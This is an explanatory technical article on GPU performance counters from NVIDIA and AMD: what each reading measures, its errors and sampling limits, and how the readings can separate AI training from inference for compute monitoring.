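# GPU hardware performance counters and what they reveal about AI workloads

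## How a GPU runs AI work and what its counters count

A hardware performance counter is a small circuit in a processor that counts how many times a certain event happens on the chip, or how many clock cycles a certain part of the chip is busy. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do much of the world's AI computing, have many counters covering their processors, matrix-multiplication units, memory and links to other chips. Programmers read them to learn why a program runs slowly. Because different kinds of work load the parts of a chip differently, the readings also give an outsider some idea of whether the chip is training an AI model, answering questions with a finished one, or doing something else, such as simulating the weather or mining cryptocurrency. How much an outsider can tell depends on how a GPU carries out its work.

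### One multiplication, from start to finish

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and a single matrix multiplication uses every part of the chip relevant here. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Suppose the list has 8,192 entries, and one layer of the model multiplies it by a table of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with 8,192 rows and columns. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin and colleagues, 2025), gives dimensions above 8,000 as usual for such layers. If the layer processes 4,096 tokens at once, the output has 33.6 million entries, each of which requires 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of roughly 550 billion operations.

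AI work on a GPU starts on the host, the computer that houses the GPU. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes how the host copies data into the GPU's memory and then launches a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU. Data and launch commands usually travel over PCIe, the standard link between a computer and its plug-in cards. A model's weights are normally copied once and then stay in GPU memory, so the model can run for hours with little PCIe traffic.

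Next the GPU divides the work among its streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. The largest version of the H100, a data-center GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation (NVIDIA, 2022), has 132 SMs. A kernel consists of many threads, often millions, grouped into equal-sized blocks. Each block goes to one SM and normally stays there until it finishes. If each block computes a 128-by-128 patch of the output, this multiplication needs 2,048 blocks. If each SM has room for one block at a time, the chip runs fifteen full rounds of 132 blocks and then a last round of 68, leaving 64 SMs idle. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* calls this the tail effect. It lowers the counter reading for SM activity, the fraction of time an SM has work assigned, averaged over all SMs, to 97% for this kernel.

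An SM runs threads in groups of 32 called warps. It holds many warps at once, so that when one stalls waiting for data, it can issue an instruction from another. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, a warp counts as active from launch to completion, even while it is stalled. An SM full of waiting warps therefore registers as busy, so high SM activity is weak evidence that the SM is doing much arithmetic.

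The multiplication happens in the tensor cores, of which the H100 has four per SM and 528 in total. A tensor core multiplies small blocks of numbers and adds the products to a running total. Other operations, such as adding two lists entry by entry, run on the SM's general arithmetic units. Tensor activity, the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores are active, therefore tracks matrix multiplication much more directly than SM activity does, though scientific programs multiply matrices too.

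Data travels to the tensor cores from the GPU's main memory (80 gigabytes on this H100) through a 50-megabyte cache that all the SMs share. At two bytes per weight, the table in the example takes up 134 megabytes. That is too large for the cache, so the chip has to stream the table from main memory each time it uses the layer.

Many models are too large or too slow for one GPU, so engineers split each multiplication across several. Two GPUs can each take half of the 8,192 terms that go into every output entry. Each produces a full-sized matrix of partial sums, and the two must exchange and add these matrices, which takes 67 megabytes of traffic in each direction with 16-bit numbers. The half-sized multiplication needs only 0.28 milliseconds at full speed. The exchange takes about 0.15 milliseconds over NVLink, the direct link between GPUs, which carries 900 gigabytes per second counting both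 directions, according to NVIDIA's specification sheet for the H100. Over PCIe, at 64 gigabytes per second each way, it would take just over 1 millisecond. Heavy NVLink traffic is thus a good sign that a job is spread over several GPUs, but it does not by itself distinguish training from inference, since engineers split models for both.

### Counters, sensors and three levels of detail

An old NVIDIA manual, the *Profiler User's Guide*, distinguishes events from metrics. An event is something the chip can count, and its value comes from a single hardware counter. A metric is a figure that software calculates from one or more events. For example, if a unit on NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor, is busy for 705 million of the chip's 1.41 billion cycles in one second, the software reports an activity of 0.5. The figure would be the same whether the busy cycles were spread evenly across the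 second or all fell within one half of it.

Power and temperature readings come from sensors, which measure physical quantities rather than count events. NVIDIA's *Management Library NVML* lists GPU core temperature, fan speed and the power draw of the whole board among the things that software can query. These readings carry information about the work, since busy tensor cores draw a lot of current and an H100 under load can draw up to 700 watts. But a power reading combines the draw of every part of the board, and temperature lags the activity that caused the heat.

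Practitioners use the word "counter" loosely. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which describes a detector of AI training, lists power draw and temperature among its nine "counters". This is harmless as long as nobody treats all the readings alike. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) notes that some readings are fractions of an interval, some are momentary values and some are running totals. The energy reading in that study, for example, is the total since the driver software last loaded, so the energy a job used is the last value minus the first, and the average over the job is meaningless.

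On NVIDIA's chips the readings come at three levels of detail:

- NVML, the basic monitoring library and, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*, the basis of the widely used nvidia-smi command, reports coarse figures such as the percentage of a short sample period in which any kernel at all was running.
- DCGM, the company's data-center monitoring software, and GPM, a part of NVML on Hopper and later GPUs, read the profiling counters, which give separate figures for the SMs, tensor cores, memory and links at little cost to the running job.
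- Profilers such as Nsight Compute examine one kernel at a time, down to the reasons its warps stalled, and often have to run the kernel repeatedly because the hardware can record only a limited number of counters in one pass.

NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t Struct Reference* gives the sample period behind the coarse figures as between a sixth of a second and one second. The multiplication above takes about 0.56 milliseconds at the H100's full speed, so a one-second reading could cover about 1,800 such multiplications. The profiling counters also yield averages over an interval and do not identify the kernel or instruction behind a value, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling*. Anyone who monitors a GPU continuously therefore has to recognise a workload by its mix of kernels and how that mix changes from one reading to the next.

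### Training and inference

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the GPU runs a batch of examples through the model, layer by layer, and compares the output with the right answer. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how a small change in that weight would affect the error. The optimizer step then uses the gradients to update the weights.

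The backward pass takes more computation than the forward pass because each multiplication in the forward pass requires two of equal size in the backward pass, one to find the gradients of the weights and one to pass the error to the previous layer. The example layer needs 550 billion operations forward and 1.1 trillion backward, which agrees with the factor of about two that Rahman and Tajdari give. They treat this extra work as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide a training run, because it has to consume energy.

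The optimizer step is small by comparison. For each weight separately, it reads the weight, its gradient and often one or two running averages of past gradients, does a little arithmetic and writes the results back. This involves no matrix multiplication, so the tensor cores are idle while the memory is busy. When several GPUs train copies of one model on different examples, they must also combine their gradients before the update, which sends a burst of traffic over the links.

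Inference is the use of a trained model. It runs only forward passes, with no gradients or optimizer step, so the weights don't change. A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and it needs a new forward pass for each token because each depends on the one before it.

Prefill and the forward pass of training are almost the same computation, since both multiply many tokens by the same weights. A monitor therefore cannot reliably identify training by detecting forward passes. It has to find signs of the backward pass, the optimizer step or the regular alternation between them. Decode looks different from all of these.

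### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

A GPU can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so a well-written kernel takes about as long as the slower of the two. Which is slower depends on the kernel's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from GPU memory. The chip's balance point is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its peak memory bandwidth. A kernel whose intensity is above the balance point is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic limits its speed, and one whose intensity is below it is memory-bound.

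The H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 trillion bytes per second. NVIDIA's specifications list 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers in the tensor cores, with an asterisk. How To Scale Your Model explains that the chip reaches that rate only with structured sparsity, which relies on a regular pattern of zeros in the matrices, and that the rate for ordinary matrices is half as high. Dividing that lower rate, 989 trillion operations per second, by the memory bandwidth gives about 295 operations per byte.

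The example layer can fall on either side of this line, depending on how many tokens it processes at once. The table assumes that the chip reads each input once, writes the output once and reaches its peak rates.

| Tokens at once | Operations | Data moved | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 billion | 134 MB | 0.14 µs | 40 µs | 1 |
| 318 | 43 billion | 145 MB | 43 µs | 43 µs | 295 |
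| 4,096 | 550 billion | 268 MB | 556 µs | 80 µs | 2,048 |

With one token, the GPU reads all 67 million weights and uses each once. The tensor cores can be busy for at most about 0.3% of the time, no matter how good the software is. With 4,096 tokens, the GPU uses each weight 4,096 times per read from memory, and the memory is mostly idle instead. When there are few tokens compared with the dimensions of the weight table, the intensity in operations per byte roughly equals the number of tokens.

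Engineers draw this as a roofline, with arithmetic intensity on the horizontal axis and the rate of arithmetic on the vertical axis. The highest rate a kernel can reach is either the chip's peak rate or the chip's memory bandwidth times the kernel's intensity, whichever is smaller. On the chart, this limit is a line that rises to the balance point and then stays flat.

Decode for a single user is at the far left of that chart. The course page *Roofline Performance Modeling* uses the example of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights of two bytes each. The GPU must read all 16 gigabytes for every new token, which gives an intensity of 1. The memory bandwidth of an H100 would limit such a model to about 209 tokens per second, and faster arithmetic would not help. But a server can decode for many users at once, using each read of the weights for all of them. With a few hundred requests in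 a batch, the weight multiplications approach the balance point. Low tensor activity with high memory activity is therefore a sign of small batches, which are common in inference but not required for it.

Training also includes memory-bound operations. NVIDIA puts layer normalization, a rescaling step between multiplications, below 10 operations per byte, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, at 0.25. This performance model is also only a first approximation. *How To Scale Your Model* reports that H100s usually reach 80 to 85% of their claimed peak, and a kernel may have to read the same input several times. A kernel can also be too small to fill the chip. NVIDIA gives the example of a single thread that does 16,000 operations on 16 bytes. Its intensity of 1,000 operations per byte would classify it as compute-bound, but it leaves nearly the whole GPU idle.

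Counter readings are enough to place a running job on the chart. Cankur and colleagues, who studied jobs on the supercomputer Perlmutter, multiply an arithmetic unit's activity fraction by its peak rate, do the same for memory, and divide the first result by the second. If an H100 shows a tensor activity of 0.3 and a memory activity of 0.6, the estimate is 297 trillion operations per second divided by 2.01 trillion bytes per second, or 148 operations per byte. That is half the balance point, so the sample counts as memory-bound. The peak rates cancel out in this comparison, so a sample counts as compute-bound when its arithmetic fraction is larger than its memory fraction. The rule is convenient but crude. A sample with an arithmetic activity of 0.02 and a memory activity of 0.01 counts as compute-bound, although the chip is probably waiting for its host or for another GPU.

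### Why anyone asks what a chip is doing

Operators of large clusters monitor GPUs mostly to find waste, such as jobs that reserve four GPUs and use one, and sometimes to find abuse, such as covert cryptocurrency mining. A newer reason for monitoring comes from proposals to report, limit or prohibit large training runs. Rahman and Tajdari summarise several of these proposals. Shavit (2023) proposed monitoring chips to verify compliance with rules on large-scale training, and Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies keep records and verify what their customers do. Scher and colleagues (2025) went further and proposed an international agreement that would restrict training above certain thresholds but still allow inference, which only works if somebody can tell the two apart on a given chip. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report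 training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Ten thousand H100s running at their full rate would need almost four months to perform that many operations, so anyone enforcing such a rule has to add up the work of many chips over many weeks and know which part of it was training.

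## Nvidia's counters one by one, and how accurate they are

Systematic errors in each chip's readings carry over into any total for thousands of chips. NVIDIA publishes a definition of every reading, but the definitions are terse and a few of the names are misleading. For example, "FP16 activity" can stay near zero while a GPU trains a model in 16-bit (FP16) numbers, because the reading excludes the tensor cores, which do nearly all of that arithmetic.

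### What each reading measures

The table combines definitions from NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the catalogue of everything DCGM can report, and NVIDIA's *GPM Enums*, the corresponding list for GPM.

| Reading | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of a short period in which any kernel was running | How much of the chip the kernel used |
| SM activity | Share of time an SM has at least one warp assigned, averaged over all SMs | Whether the warps are computing or waiting |
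| SM occupancy | Resident warps as a share of the most the SMs can hold | Whether more warps would speed up the work |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active, in any number format | The number format, and so the number of operations |
| HMMA, IMMA and DFMA activity | Tensor activity for 16-bit floating-point, integer and 64-bit floating-point work | 8-bit floating-point (FP8) work as a separate category |
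| FP64, FP32 and FP16 activity | Share of cycles in which the general arithmetic units for 64-, 32- or 16-bit numbers are active | All tensor-core work |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which data moves to or from GPU memory | Data that the on-chip caches supply |
| NVLink bytes | Data sent to and received from other GPUs | The content, and the timing within the interval |
| PCIe bytes | Data sent to and received from the host | The content, and the timing within the interval |
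| Memory used | Megabytes of GPU memory that programs have reserved | Whether the programs read or write that memory |
| Power | Draw of the whole board, in watts | Which part of the board draws it |
| Energy | Running total in millijoules since the driver last loaded | When the chip used the energy |

GPU utilization is the figure most people see, because nvidia-smi prints it, but it is the least informative. It is 100% even when a kernel keeps one SM busy and leaves the other 131 idle. The *DCGM Metrics Reference*, a guide from Harvard's Kempner Institute, says it can also stay high during overhead.

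SM activity is better because it falls when part of the chip has no work. On an H100 with 132 SMs, SM activity over one second is 0.25 whether a kernel occupies 33 SMs for the whole second or all 132 for a quarter of it. NVIDIA says effective use of a GPU requires an SM activity of at least 0.8, though reaching that level doesn't guarantee it. It also says a value below 0.5 probably indicates a problem.

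SM occupancy is the number of warps resident on an SM as a fraction of the maximum it can hold. An A100 SM can hold 64 warps, or 2,048 threads, so 16 resident warps give an occupancy of 0.25. More warps help a kernel that spends its time waiting for memory, but they may do nothing for one already limited by arithmetic.

There is some evidence that, of these readings, SM activity tracks physical work best. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher et al., 2026) compared the readings with power draw on 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University over four weeks. The correlation with power, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, was highest for SM activity, at 0.95. It was 0.86 for GPM's version of GPU utilization, which comes from continuous counters, 0.84 for SM occupancy, and 0.79 for nvidia-smi's GPU utilization, which comes from samples. Power is only a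 proxy for work, but the ranking is consistent with what each reading is defined to measure.

Tensor activity is the most useful single reading for AI, and it is also ambiguous. NVIDIA lists three situations that all produce a value of 0.2. Other readings can tell them apart, as long as the clock speed stays constant:

| Situation | GPU utilization | SM activity | Tensor activity |
|---|---|---|---|
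| A fifth of the SMs use their tensor cores fully and the rest are idle | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All SMs use their tensor cores a fifth of the time and otherwise wait for data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| All SMs use their tensor cores fully for a fifth of the interval, then the chip idles | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Real jobs mix these situations within a single second, so in practice the separation is rarely this clean.

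The tensor variants should help identify the number format a workload uses, which matters because an H100 does twice as many FP8 operations per second as FP16 operations. However, the documentation is patchy. The Kempner Institute lists a separate field for FP8, but NVIDIA's catalogue has none. The Kempner Institute also assigns GPM's DMMA variant to 32-bit formats, whereas Wassermann and colleagues list only integer, half-precision and double-precision variants. It would help an operator who depends on these fields to run a known load and see which readings change.

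The FP64 reading helps distinguish scientific computing from AI, because many scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic and AI models rarely do. The Kempner Institute uses it to classify jobs as scientific computing. The FP32 reading is less specific because on some chips it also includes integer arithmetic.

Memory activity would read 1 if data moved in every cycle, but NVIDIA puts the highest achievable value at about 0.8, so a reading of 0.75 means that the memory is nearly saturated. GPM's version measures the volume of data moved, as a share of the theoretical maximum bandwidth, rather than the share of busy cycles. The "memory utilization" that nvidia-smi prints is the share of time in which the memory was busy, as *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues, 2026) points out, and it can't be converted into bytes.

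The readings for PCIe and NVLink traffic are simpler. PCIe figures include the headers sent with each packet of data. NVLink figures exclude headers according to NVIDIA's profiling documentation, but include them according to its field catalogue. This discrepancy hardly matters for checking whether GPUs are exchanging data, but it limits how closely anyone can match NVLink traffic to the expected size of a model's gradients.

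### Sampling, gaps and stale values

DCGM delivers profiling readings once a second by default and every 100 milliseconds at the fastest. With GPM, a program takes two samples at different times and calls the library to calculate the metrics for the interval between them, as NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* describes. Wassermann and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as the minimum interval.

Both methods average over the interval, so a short burst raises the reading, but the reading alone can't be used to work out how fast or how long the burst was. If a GPU sends gradients over NVLink at 400 gigabytes per second for 25 milliseconds and then nothing for the rest of the second, the one-second reading is 10 gigabytes per second.

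The workload can also change during a measurement interval. In a test NVIDIA ran on an A100, the first nonzero tensor reading was 0.527 and the following ones were all about 0.93. The load most likely began partway through the first of these intervals, so the 0.527 probably averages idle time with work at the later rate.

The tensor counter averages over 30 seconds at most, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA engineers. Collecting it less often than that gives an average of averages instead of a true average over the interval.

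Some readings can't be recorded at the same time because they need the same hardware. The V100, a data-center GPU from 2017, cannot record SM activity and tensor activity together, but the T4 can. When a user requests an incompatible set, DCGM switches between groups of counters and estimates each reading from the part of the interval in which it was recorded, which NVIDIA calls multiplexing. Two readings with the same timestamp may therefore describe different moments. At high sampling rates, multiplexing also produces zeros, which a classifier could misread as an idle chip.

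Other gaps appear when an engineer uses a profiler such as Nsight Compute, which needs the same counters. To avoid a conflict, someone with administrator rights pauses DCGM's profiling for every GPU and every user of that DCGM service, and DCGM returns blank values until collection resumes. Wassermann and colleagues saw no such interference between GPM and the profilers.

A reading can also be missing because the operator did not enable it. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, DCGM Exporter, which passes DCGM's readings to monitoring databases, collects tensor activity, memory activity, PCIe and NVLink traffic, memory used, power and energy by default. It leaves out SM activity, SM occupancy and the FP64, FP32 and FP16 readings unless the operator enables them. An archive built on the defaults therefore lacks the SM reading needed to resolve the ambiguity in tensor activity and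 the FP64 reading that helps to identify simulations. The program also skips profiling fields that the GPU does not support, and it checks only the first GPU in the machine to determine support.

Software support for the counters varies even among recent chips. The GB10, the chip in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer, has a CPU and a GPU that share one memory. Panigrahy and colleagues tested two GB10 machines and found that DCGM's profiling would not load on either and that no standard tool reported the GPU's memory traffic. The hardware could still count that traffic accurately. They used a separate program to read five counters in the GPU's cache every 10 milliseconds, and when they moved known amounts of data, their totals were within 0.28% of the correct figure on one machine and within 0.005% on the other.

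Sparse sampling is most misleading when a job has distinct stages. *OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) describes a system that recommends GPU settings for serving language models on a Harvard cluster where DCGM records a value every 60 seconds. SM activity averaged 21% over whole jobs, which included the quiet minutes while the software started up, and 51% over the period when the model was answering requests. Average power was 132 watts over whole jobs and 189 watts over that period. When Balamurugan and Bush tried to predict SM and tensor activity from a job's settings, the typical error was close to 100%. They attribute the error to the 60-second sampling and exclude both readings from the system's recommendations.

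Values can also arrive late. Wassermann and colleagues ran a job for 46 seconds while nvidia-smi printed GPM readings every 90 seconds. The job's PCIe traffic should have appeared in the line printed at 17:19:36 but appeared in the next one, at 17:21:07. Anyone who matches these readings to a job log has to shift them by one interval, or they will attribute one job's activity to another.

### From tensor activity to operations per second

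Multiplying tensor activity by the chip's peak rate gives an estimate of how much arithmetic it is doing:

operations per second ≈ tensor activity × peak rate

In the A100 test, a load generator called dcgmproftester ran 16-bit matrix multiplications for ten seconds and reported about 253 trillion operations per second, which is 81% of the chip's peak of 312 trillion for this work. DCGM showed a tensor activity of 0.93 during the run. Multiplying the peak by that activity gives an estimate of 290 trillion, about 15% too high.

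A slow clock would explain the gap, because tensor activity is a share of cycles, while the peak rate assumes that the chip runs at its maximum clock speed. Dividing 0.81 by 0.93 gives 0.87, so the figures agree if the clock ran at about 87% of its rated 1,410 megahertz, or roughly 1,230 megahertz. This speed is inferred, since NVIDIA doesn't give the clock speed for the test.

It is a plausible one, though, because GPUs lower their clocks under heavy load to stay within power and temperature limits. Pedersen and colleagues recorded an H100's clock a thousand times a second during a large 16-bit multiplication. It moved between about 1,201 and 1,558 megahertz, with a mean of 1,352. They therefore add the clock to the formula:

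operations per second ≈ tensor activity × (current clock ÷ maximum tensor clock) × peak rate

The H100's SMs can run at up to 1,980 megahertz, but its tensor cores reach only 1,830 for 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The published peak of 989 trillion operations per second is calculated at the lower clock, so that is the right maximum to divide by. Dividing by 1,980 would make every estimate about 8% too low. At the mean clock of 1,352 megahertz, even a tensor activity of 1 would correspond to about 731 trillion operations per second.

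DCGM reports the clock speed at a single moment, not an average over time. Pedersen and colleagues tested how much this matters by running matrix multiplication continuously for 50 minutes on a GB200, a newer chip. With one clock reading every 30 seconds, the error in the average stayed within about 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that periodic readings are accurate enough for a long, steady job, but a single reading of a job that keeps starting and stopping could be much further off.

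Padding is another source of error. Kernels divide a matrix into tiles of fixed size and fill incomplete tiles with zeros, which the tensor cores also multiply. If the tiles are 128 entries wide and the output matrix has 4,100 rows and columns, the kernel needs 33 tiles in each direction. These cover 4,224 rows and columns, so the chip does about 6% more arithmetic than the problem requires. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average excess of 2 to 3% and a maximum of about 9% for square matrices with at least 4,096 rows and dimensions that were multiples of 128. Below 512 rows, the excess could be more than 50%.

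Padding inflates tensor core activity readings more in inference than in training. When a model decodes for a single user, each matrix multiplication has only one row of useful input. Tensor cores work on blocks at least eight entries wide, so a kernel that uses them could register several times as much activity as the useful arithmetic requires. The reading would still be low, but it would lead to a large overestimate of useful operations.

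To measure the combined error, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each of several number formats, five minutes each, and compared the clock-corrected estimate with the true rate. The average error was 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points of peak on the H100 and 0.6 to 2.1 on the GB200. Correcting for padding reduced the H100 error to 0.5 points or less, but this requires a separate profiling run to count the operations in each multiplication, so someone who has only the readings cannot do it.

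Agreement is weaker for real training jobs. Across 608 jobs on H100s, average utilization was 25.0% of peak according to the counters and 25.1% according to the training software, but the two figures for each job differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points. Some of the largest differences came from mistakes in the software's formulas for counting operations, so the comparison doesn't put a clear limit on the counters' error. This matters for anyone estimating a training run's total compute.

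An outside observer who doesn't know the number format could misjudge throughput by a factor of two, a much larger error than any from clocks or padding. Tensor activity has the same value whether the tensor cores process 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. At full clock and a tensor activity of 0.5, an H100 performs about 495 trillion operations per second in FP16 and about 989 trillion in FP8.

NVIDIA's current field lists include running totals of the cycles in which the SMs and the tensor cores have been active. A tensor core does a fixed number of operations per active cycle in a given format, so the increase in the tensor core total should give the number of operations regardless of clock speed. The format would still have to come from another source.

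### Arithmetic intensity from two readings

The same estimate, divided by the rate of memory traffic, gives the arithmetic intensity that places a job on the roofline:

arithmetic intensity ≈ (tensor activity × peak rate) ÷ (memory activity × peak bandwidth)

In the earlier H100 example, with activities of 0.3 and 0.6, this gave 148 operations per byte. If the chip's clock is at 1,352 megahertz rather than 1,830, the numerator shrinks and the result is 109. The job's classification doesn't change, because the slower clock also lowers the chip's balance point from 295 to about 218 operations per byte, and the job is still at half of it. Comparing the two activity fractions directly is therefore more robust than quoting an intensity.

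Memory activity has a practical ceiling of about 0.8, while tensor activity can reach at least 0.93, judging by the A100 test. A job with a tensor activity of 0.78 and a memory activity of 0.75 is therefore closer to its memory limit, even though the higher tensor figure makes it look compute-bound.

The formula also breaks down when memory or tensor activity is at or near zero. During the A100 test, DCGM showed a memory activity of 0.000, presumably because the load generator reused data already on the chip. The estimated intensity is then infinite. A simulation that uses only the general FP64 units has a tensor activity of zero, so an analyst has to use FP64 activity and the FP64 peak rate instead. Leaving out non-tensor operations makes little difference for language models, since matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer, according to a figure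 that Pedersen and colleagues cite.

### The Aachen correction for clock speed

The clock also distorts SM activity. Wassermann and colleagues expected SM activity never to exceed GPU utilization, since no SM can be busy when no kernel is running, but on their H100s it sometimes did. This happens because GPM measures GPU utilization as a share of time and SM activity as a share of clock cycles. An idle GPU slows its clock, so idle periods make up a smaller share of cycles than of time.

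Suppose every SM is busy for half a second at 1,900 megahertz, and the chip then idles for half a second at 345 megahertz. The busy half contains 950 million cycles and the idle half about 173 million. SM activity is 950 divided by 1,123, or 0.85, although the SMs were busy for just half the time. An operator can prevent this by locking the clock, but this wastes energy or reduces performance.

Wassermann and colleagues instead correct the reading afterwards, and demonstrate the method on an interval with a raw SM activity of 0.30. GPM's GPU utilization is 0.60, so a kernel was running for 60% of the time. Two of the monitor's ten clock readings, 345 and 900 megahertz, are low enough to show that the chip had slowed down, so the method treats it as slowed for 20% of the time, at an average of 622.5 megahertz. In the remaining 20%, the clock was high but no kernel was running, and the method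 assumes a clock of 2,000 megahertz.

The other eight clock readings average 1,887.5 megahertz. They cover both the time with a kernel running and the time when the chip was waiting at high speed, in a ratio of three to one. If the waiting part ran at 2,000 megahertz, the part with a kernel must have run at 1,850. The average clock over the whole interval is then

0.60 × 1,850 + 0.20 × 622.5 + 0.20 × 2,000 = 1,634.5 megahertz

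and the corrected SM activity is

(1,634.5 × 0.30) ÷ (1,850 × 0.60) ≈ 0.44

The correction converts a share of cycles into a share of time and excludes the time when no kernel was running. Dividing 0.30 by 0.60 gives 0.50, and adjusting for the clock lowers that to 0.44. Over the whole interval, including the idle part, the SMs were active about 26% of the time (0.44 × 0.60), so the raw reading of 30% was slightly too high as a share of time.

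The team then checked raw and corrected values against Nsight Compute's measurements for several programs, each running on one H100. The correction reduced the average error from 28.35 to 2.31 percentage points for SM activity and from 8.74 to 0.95 for SM occupancy.

Only part of the 28-point raw error is a fault in the counter. Nsight Compute measures only the time in which kernels run, whereas GPM also averages over the gaps between them, so their values would differ even at a constant clock. Those gaps help identify a workload, so it makes sense to keep GPU utilization next to the corrected value. The test programs were a chemistry code, a linear-algebra benchmark and a suite of scientific programs. None was a language model, so the size of the error for AI work is unknown. Tensor activity also sometimes exceeded GPU utilization, which suggests that it needs a similar correction.

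### Errors in power and energy readings

Power readings are convenient because nvidia-smi provides them without special software. NVIDIA's documentation gives their accuracy as plus or minus 5 watts. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested that figure with a program that switches between heavy arithmetic and sleep at precise intervals. The program ran on more than 70 GPUs, about 20 of which also had a power meter between the card and its supply.

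The error in the power reading was roughly plus or minus 5 percent, instead of 5 watts. At the H100's maximum of 700 watts, 5 percent would be 35 watts. The likely cause is the small resistor the board uses to measure current, since manufacturers specify the tolerance of such parts as a percentage. The external meter used for comparison is accurate only to within half an ampere, about 6 watts at 12 volts, and it misses one supply line that can carry up to 10 watts. Those limits could explain a small constant offset, but hardly an error that grows in proportion to the load.

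On any one card, reported power rose almost perfectly linearly with actual power, so the readings are safe for comparing two jobs on the same GPU. They are less reliable for comparing different GPUs, because two cards each drawing 700 watts could report 665 and 735.

Timing causes larger errors. On the A100, nvidia-smi updates its power figure about every 100 milliseconds, but the figure covers only the last 25 milliseconds. For one program lasting 325 milliseconds, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts depending on which moments the sensor measured. When Yang and colleagues repeated a load with a 100-millisecond cycle, the energy error had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting 25-millisecond delays, so that the sensor measured different parts of the cycle, reduced this to below 5%.

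The H100's instantaneous power reading uses the same 25-millisecond window. Its default reading is an average over one second, which leaves no gaps but smooths away any faster pattern. NVIDIA added the choice between the two with driver version 530 in 2023. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external power meter, notes that even the instantaneous option provides only about ten new values per second.

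Partial sampling can also create false patterns in the power readings. Yang and colleagues ran a load with a cycle of almost exactly 100 milliseconds on an A100, and the reported power drifted slowly between high and low values because the sensor caught a slightly different part of the cycle each time. By the same arithmetic, a training job whose steps last 101 milliseconds could show a false cycle of about ten seconds. A classifier that looks for the rhythm of training in power readings would then detect the wrong period.

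The running total is the better measure of energy over a whole job. Wassermann and colleagues calculated average power from it because, they say, the chip adds it up continuously. If the total comes from the same sensor as the power reading, the error of about 5 percent still applies.

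## The equivalent counters on AMD, Google, Amazon and other chips

Neural networks load any AI chip in much the same way, so other makers' counters measure mostly the same things as NVIDIA's. But their definitions, units and sampling differ, and makers sometimes use the same name for different quantities.

### AMD Instinct

AMD's data-center GPUs, the Instinct series, have a similar structure to NVIDIA's. They have compute units instead of SMs, groups of threads called wavefronts instead of warps, and matrix units that run MFMA (matrix fused multiply-add) instructions. AMD's Device Metrics Exporter passes readings to monitoring databases. According to AMD's *List of Available Metrics*, it offers general readings, such as power, memory used and the activity of the graphics and memory engines, and more detailed profiling readings of the compute units and matrix units.

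The profiling readings are off by default. AMD's *Metrics Exporter* notes that the exporter itself is also off by default on clusters that use AMD's software for Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers. The hardware supports only one profiler at a time, so operators have to switch the profiling readings off while a developer profiles an application. Many archives of AMD data therefore probably hold only the general readings. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, the documentation for a cluster management toolkit, lists utilization, temperature, memory, power and clock speeds for AMD chips, collected every 10 seconds by default, but nothing on the matrix units or links.

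AMD's GPU_PROF_SM_ACTIVE reading is the percentage of time in which the chip processes vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. Despite the name, it differs from NVIDIA's SM activity, which also includes time when warps are waiting. If every compute unit held wavefronts for a full second, but they waited for memory for 85% of it and processed vector instructions for the rest, AMD's reading would be about 15%. NVIDIA's SM activity would be 1.0 in the equivalent case. It is unclear from AMD's definition whether matrix instructions count as vector instructions, though AMD's profiler keeps vector and matrix operations separate, according to AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*.

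AMD's equivalent of the tensor activity counter is GPU_PROF_TENSOR_ACTIVE_PERCENT, which measures the utilization of the MFMA units. GPU_MMA_ACTIVITY, a reading AMD has since retired, covered the multimedia engines, even though "MMA" often stands for matrix multiply-accumulate.

In some respects AMD's profiling readings are more informative than NVIDIA's. They include the number of 16-, 32- and 64-bit operations executed and the kilobytes read from and written to GPU memory. If the operation counts include matrix work, which AMD's brief descriptions don't specify, dividing them by the bytes gives the arithmetic intensity without needing peak rates or clock speeds. However, AMD doesn't count 8-bit operations separately, and some Instinct chips have no counters for floating-point operations. AMD was still validating the MI200 series counters in January 2024, according to its *MI200 performance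 counters and metrics* (2024).

AMD reports running totals of the data sent and received over each XGMI link between GPUs, its counterpart to NVLink. In AMD's sample output for one GPU, the first of eight links shows no traffic and each of the other seven shows 2.8 to 2.9 terabytes received. This even spread would be expected if all eight GPUs in a server were working on one job. AMD does not yet report separate totals for data sent and received over PCIe, but lists them as a future feature.

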